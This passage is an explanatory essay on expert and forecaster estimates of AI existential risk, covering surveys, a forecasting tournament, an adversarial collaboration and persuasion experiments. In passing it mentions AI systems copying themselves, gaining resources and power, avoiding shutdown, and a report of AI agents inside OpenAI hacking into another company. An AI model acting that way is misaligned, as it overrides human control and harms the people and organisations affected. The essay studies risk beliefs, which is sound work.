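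A smaller survey asked one group of AI researchers about both probabilities and priorities. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of them favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey appears to be one by the news site Cybernews, whose figures match. Cybernews questioned 103 AI paper authors online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

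Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of the 103 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. But 37.9% saw malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years and 28.2% chose economic and political effects, both ahead of misaligned AI. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause. With so few respondents, each percentage could be off by about 10 points by chance, and self-selection could add to the error.

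O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that the AI Impacts format treats researchers as if they had special insight into the future and hides their uncertainty and diversity. In a summary of their own survey, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they say experts' answers are useful for showing how people close to the technology perceive risk, not for predicting what will happen. The criticism applies more to headlines that report a single median than to the survey itself, since Grace and colleagues publish the full spread of answers and stress how wide it is. But asking for a percentage does leave out respondents who think the question has no sensible numerical answer.

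### Do the probabilities mean anything?

Some researchers refuse to give a number. In November 2026, Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarised a poll by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, which asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control was before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, answered 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and another group thought nobody knew enough to estimate it.

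Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed that last position in a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. A trustworthy probability usually comes from past cases, as when an insurer counts car accidents, or from a well-tested theory, as when an astronomer calculates the path of an asteroid. AI has never caused an extinction, and there is no accepted theory for calculating how likely it is to do so, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. They can build up a record on questions that resolve often, but that record is weak evidence of their skill with rare or unprecedented events. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates.

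These forecasts are very hard to check. If humanity is flourishing in 2100, that will fit a forecast of 5% as well as one of 25%, and if AI has killed everyone, nobody will be left to compare them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Geoffrey Hinton, who takes the danger very seriously, concedes that "nobody knows how to estimate it". But according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he called a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate".

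The AI Impacts results on dates also support the sceptics. If respondents had a settled picture of how AI will develop, asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" should not have moved their expected dates by 56 years. Their answers on extinction varied less, with medians of 5% or 10% in every version. But this consistency may come from a stable attitude, such as "unlikely but worth worrying about", that people translate into a convenient round number.

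Grace accepts much of this. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she calls the forecasts rough estimates and says there is little reason to think they are highly reliable. She defends collecting them partly because the surveys disprove the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Her other reason is that governments deciding whether to regulate AI carefully or to rush it have to guess what AI will do, even if nobody writes down a number. Where no good model exists, she would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of one official.

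Grace's first argument succeeds, since it needs only a reliable record of opinion. Her second gives officials a reason to investigate, but it doesn't justify using 10% in a cost-benefit calculation. Dietterich's suggestion in Scientific American that someone fund careful analysis of each risk is compatible with both arguments, and Grace also thinks that dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

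### The beliefs behind the numbers

Much of the gap between published figures comes from differences in samples and definitions, but researchers also disagree widely within the same survey. In one AI Impacts survey round, a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. They all received the same invitation and chose among the same few wordings, so the difference must come mostly from what they believe.

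AI Impacts asked about some relevant beliefs in its 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues summarised Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and 54% of respondents thought it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents didn't generally think the problem was more valuable to work on today than others. Another question listed eleven traits that some AI systems might have by 2043, and the median respondent gave only one of them, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance. The main results present these answers separately from the probabilities of extinction, so they don't show which beliefs go with a high estimate.

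Two other results in the series bear on Field's explanation that unfamiliarity lowers concern. In one, 55% of researchers attributed people's worry about future AI risks "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Many experts therefore think the reverse, that ignorance produces concern. In the other, researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as the whole sample, whereas we would expect a lower one if Field were right. This is only weak evidence against him, because a median that tends to land on round numbers can hide a real difference, and having thought about a subject isn't the same as having read the literature.

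Field's survey asks about experts' beliefs but not their probabilities, and its nine statements may have missed something important. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for written reasons, forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. None of Field's statements is about how governments would respond, and someone who knows all four of his safety terms could still take either side.

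## Do the arguments change experts' minds, and what follows for communicating AI risk?

If the unfamiliarity explanation is right, sceptics who study the arguments should become more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two relevant studies, a large tournament with cash prizes and an eight-week project with 22 people, and the sceptics barely changed their views in either. But most of these sceptics were generalist forecasters, so unfamiliarity could still matter more among the machine-learning researchers Field surveyed.

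### Four months of paid persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people whose forecasts had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes how they competed in teams for money. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, people earned bonuses if they wrote persuasive explanations and also predicted the other participants' forecasts well. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, the organisers wanted to know whether skill at predicting other people's views is an early sign of reliability.

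The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For a wider category of AI-caused catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

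Defenders of the unfamiliarity explanation can reply that many participants never studied the arguments properly. Rosenberg and colleagues quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that many participants were new to the subject and had to absorb it alongside a dozen other questions. Some participants complained about the format in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by then. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. A third commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

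### Eighty hours with the other side

Rosenberg and colleagues ran the follow-up in April and May 2023, partly to answer this objection. They used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's case fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put it above 10%. The sceptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and related material. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group and tried to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant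 spent 31.

The table shows their estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not futures in which AI takes control and civilisation continues.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% |
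| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

The most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Among the sceptics, the highest final estimate was 20,000 times the lowest.

The arguments probably changed experts' minds even less than the medians suggest. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which had just come out. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

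Both groups also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. Each person estimated how likely an event was and how likely catastrophe would be with and without it. From these estimates, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how far apart two people would be, on average, once they knew the answer. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Knowing the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

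A worked example shows why even a good crux leaves so much disagreement. Suppose a sceptic puts catastrophe at 1% and thinks a crux event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 0.41%:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

Rosenberg and colleagues use these figures to illustrate how informative the better cruxes were. The sceptic's estimate more than triples after the event but is still far below 20%.

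The two groups were much closer about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population and very low human well-being. This question covered more outcomes as well as a longer period, so the broader definition may explain some of the agreement. But a broader outcome didn't close the gap within this century. The sceptics gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, while the concerned group gave 32%.

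### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Across three language-model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and domain experts 24.6%, according to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. For the Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

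These misses count against any sceptic who relied on slow AI progress. They don't show that 0.38% was too low an estimate of extinction risk, because someone can expect rapid progress and still think humanity will survive it. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy barely correlated with beliefs about long-term risk. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. That rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that never happened, and it would have failed badly on AI.

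### What is left of the unfamiliarity explanation?

The adversarial collaboration shows that a person can know the case for AI risk well and still find it unconvincing. The sceptics had read the material, debated it for weeks and shown that they could summarise it, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their 0.12% estimate.

The implications for other sceptics are less clear. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people whose forecasts in the tournament were below 1%, which excluded anyone the tournament had persuaded to go higher. The project therefore tested the arguments on an unusually resistant group. Most of its members were also forecasters, used to starting from how often something has happened before. The median AI researcher in the AI Impacts surveys gave 5% or 10%, many times the sceptics' figure.

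A direct test would be to recruit machine-learning researchers who hadn't encountered the arguments, randomly assign some of them to study the literature for weeks, and compare the two groups' p(doom) estimates. Until someone does this, unfamiliarity remains a plausible cause of low concern among some researchers, though it can't explain in general why informed people disagree.

### Other reasons to disagree

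Most sceptics in the adversarial collaboration expected powerful AI this century. Their median probability that AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. The first factor in Growiec and Prettner's formula would therefore be about 0.9 for both groups, and nearly all of the gap between their risk estimates would have to come from the takeover and misalignment factors. These sceptics differ from the 42% of Field's respondents who thought AGI was too far away to worry about. Some of the collaboration's sceptics argued, however, that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

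The sceptics differed from the concerned group mainly over the speed of change. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, which summarises an interview with Ezra Karger, describes the same contrast between abrupt and gradual change. It adds that sceptics generally think the world is more resilient, and that the two sides disagree about whether humanity can coordinate to regulate AI.

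The two groups also began from different assumptions about who bears the burden of proof. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and were more willing to follow a theoretical argument to its conclusion. Someone who expects slow change will want strong evidence before taking a new argument for doom seriously, while someone who starts from the extinctions will expect proof from whoever says we will be safe.

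People's general outlook may explain both positions. In the tournament, those who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and knowledge of AI safety wouldn't explain that pattern.

Selection and incentives could bias either side. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage quoted under the announcement. That movement has long treated AI risk as a priority. Open Philanthropy funded the adversarial collaboration, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. Cynics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* suspect that AI companies stress the danger to attract regulation that would keep out competitors. On the other side, Kestin and Soares (2026) suggest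 in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that AI researchers' choice of career could bias them towards low estimates. These studies can't measure how much selection and incentives affect the estimates, and a person with a motive may still be right.

Differences in moral values seem to matter less. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down what guests had said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. For existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the underlying premises on which each pair of speakers disagreed. On average, 40.1% of these root disagreements were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about current facts and 11.1% about values.

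Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are at opposite ends of the p(doom) range, but both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether a world with many good AIs could recover from a disaster caused by a bad one.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample of AI researchers, and speakers often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues had the models infer missing premises, which reduces the second problem if the inferences are correct. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for 30 speakers. Rosenberg and colleagues reached similar results by a very different method.

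### Messages that researchers have tested

The best experimental support for Field's explanation comes from a lecture. In March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, present *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments with a moderator for 35 and then took questions from the audience. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the mean estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much they said they already knew:

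| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, as the unfamiliarity explanation predicts. But they had not been significantly less worried than the others beforehand, though Field's account implies they should have been. The fall in worry among self-described experts comes from two people.

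Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and one of them gave the talk while the other moderated. They acknowledge that people who have just heard a talk about extinction may feel pressure to report a higher number. They surveyed people only on the day of the talk, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment with 815 US residents recruited online. One group of 97 read extracts from three articles on catastrophic risks from AI, and afterwards rated AI's effect on society less favourably. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times more likely if the group's average opinion had changed than if it hadn't. This measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not how large the change was.

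The same readers became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of 37. That result is less reliable because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading, and the second set may simply have prompted more pessimistic answers. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the reading changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the topic closest to p(doom).

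The other 718 people read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions described the systems in human terms, such as thinking and making decisions, and others did not. For 12 of 13 outcomes, the combined evidence favoured no difference between the versions. Field's two camps see AI as a tool or as an agent. Reading one article that describes AI in human terms apparently doesn't push people towards the second view, although Hou and colleagues note that repeated exposure might.

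The format of a probability can have a far larger effect. A commenter on the tournament announcement pointed to a public survey in the full report, in which people gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An Institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among experts and superforecasters. The survey tested how people state a probability, not whether they react differently to reading "10%" and "1 in 10".

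None of these experiments was designed for AI researchers. Field's randomised readings were, but he had too few participants to detect a modest effect.

### Advice that still needs a test

Field recommends beginning with the basic concepts, but his data don't show that this works better than beginning anywhere else. He also reports that, in Vael Gates's interviews, machine-learning researchers preferred material that was written for them by others in their field and was more technical and less philosophical.

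The two pieces of advice conflict, because instrumental convergence and coherent extrapolated volition are rather philosophical concepts, and a communicator who begins with them may lose the audience Gates describes. A communicator could follow both by introducing instrumental convergence through an experiment on a current model and then giving the general argument. But Gates's finding is only about whether people liked a text, which is different from whether it persuaded them.

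The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were typically not persuaded by theoretical arguments, but they expected to change their minds if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities. The concerned participants' most important uncertainties tended to be about alignment research. A communicator who addresses one group's main question may therefore not address the other's.

In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company, according to the Los Angeles Times. This falls short of an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown, but it is much closer to the evidence the sceptics wanted than another essay would be. Asking the same 11 people for new estimates would be an easy way to test whether such evidence changes their minds.

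Communicators may not need to fully resolve the disagreement over p(doom), because it may be easier to win agreement on precautions than on probabilities. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of mass death called for the same policy response.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes replacing the single p(doom) number with two, called "belief" and "plausibility". Suppose a die has a star on one side, no star on two sides and three sides you haven't seen. Your belief in a star is 1/6, counting only what you know, and its plausibility is 4/6, counting everything you can't rule out. An official who sees a wide gap between the two can tell that ignorance is the main problem. This seems a more honest way to describe AI risk than one percentage, but officials might find two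 numbers harder to use.

### How to read "more than 10%"

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the company, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%. Many readers have probably seen this reported only as a 10% chance of doom.

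Hubinger's 10% was for human extinction. AI Impacts' median for 2024 was also 10%, but it had no deadline and included futures in which people survive but are powerless, so his claim is much stronger. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 10–25% for "a catastrophic outcome", which could include outcomes well short of extinction.

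The reporting also changed the time span. The Los Angeles Times article says "within the next decade", which means until about 2036, but the summary above it says "this decade". If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 10% by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year.

Neither news report gives a condition for Hubinger's estimate. He might have meant the risk if companies continue as they are, or the overall risk, allowing for the chance that governments intervene. The distinction matters because warning people about a disaster can help prevent it. Three of the concerned forecasters in 2023 lowered their estimates because policymakers had begun to respond.

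Finally, readers need to know who made an estimate. Hubinger has inside knowledge of frontier AI, and he also chose a career in preventing the outcome he fears. The estimate he posted on social media was his own, not Anthropic's. The views of two outspoken employees also aren't enough to establish what "the people building AI" believe.
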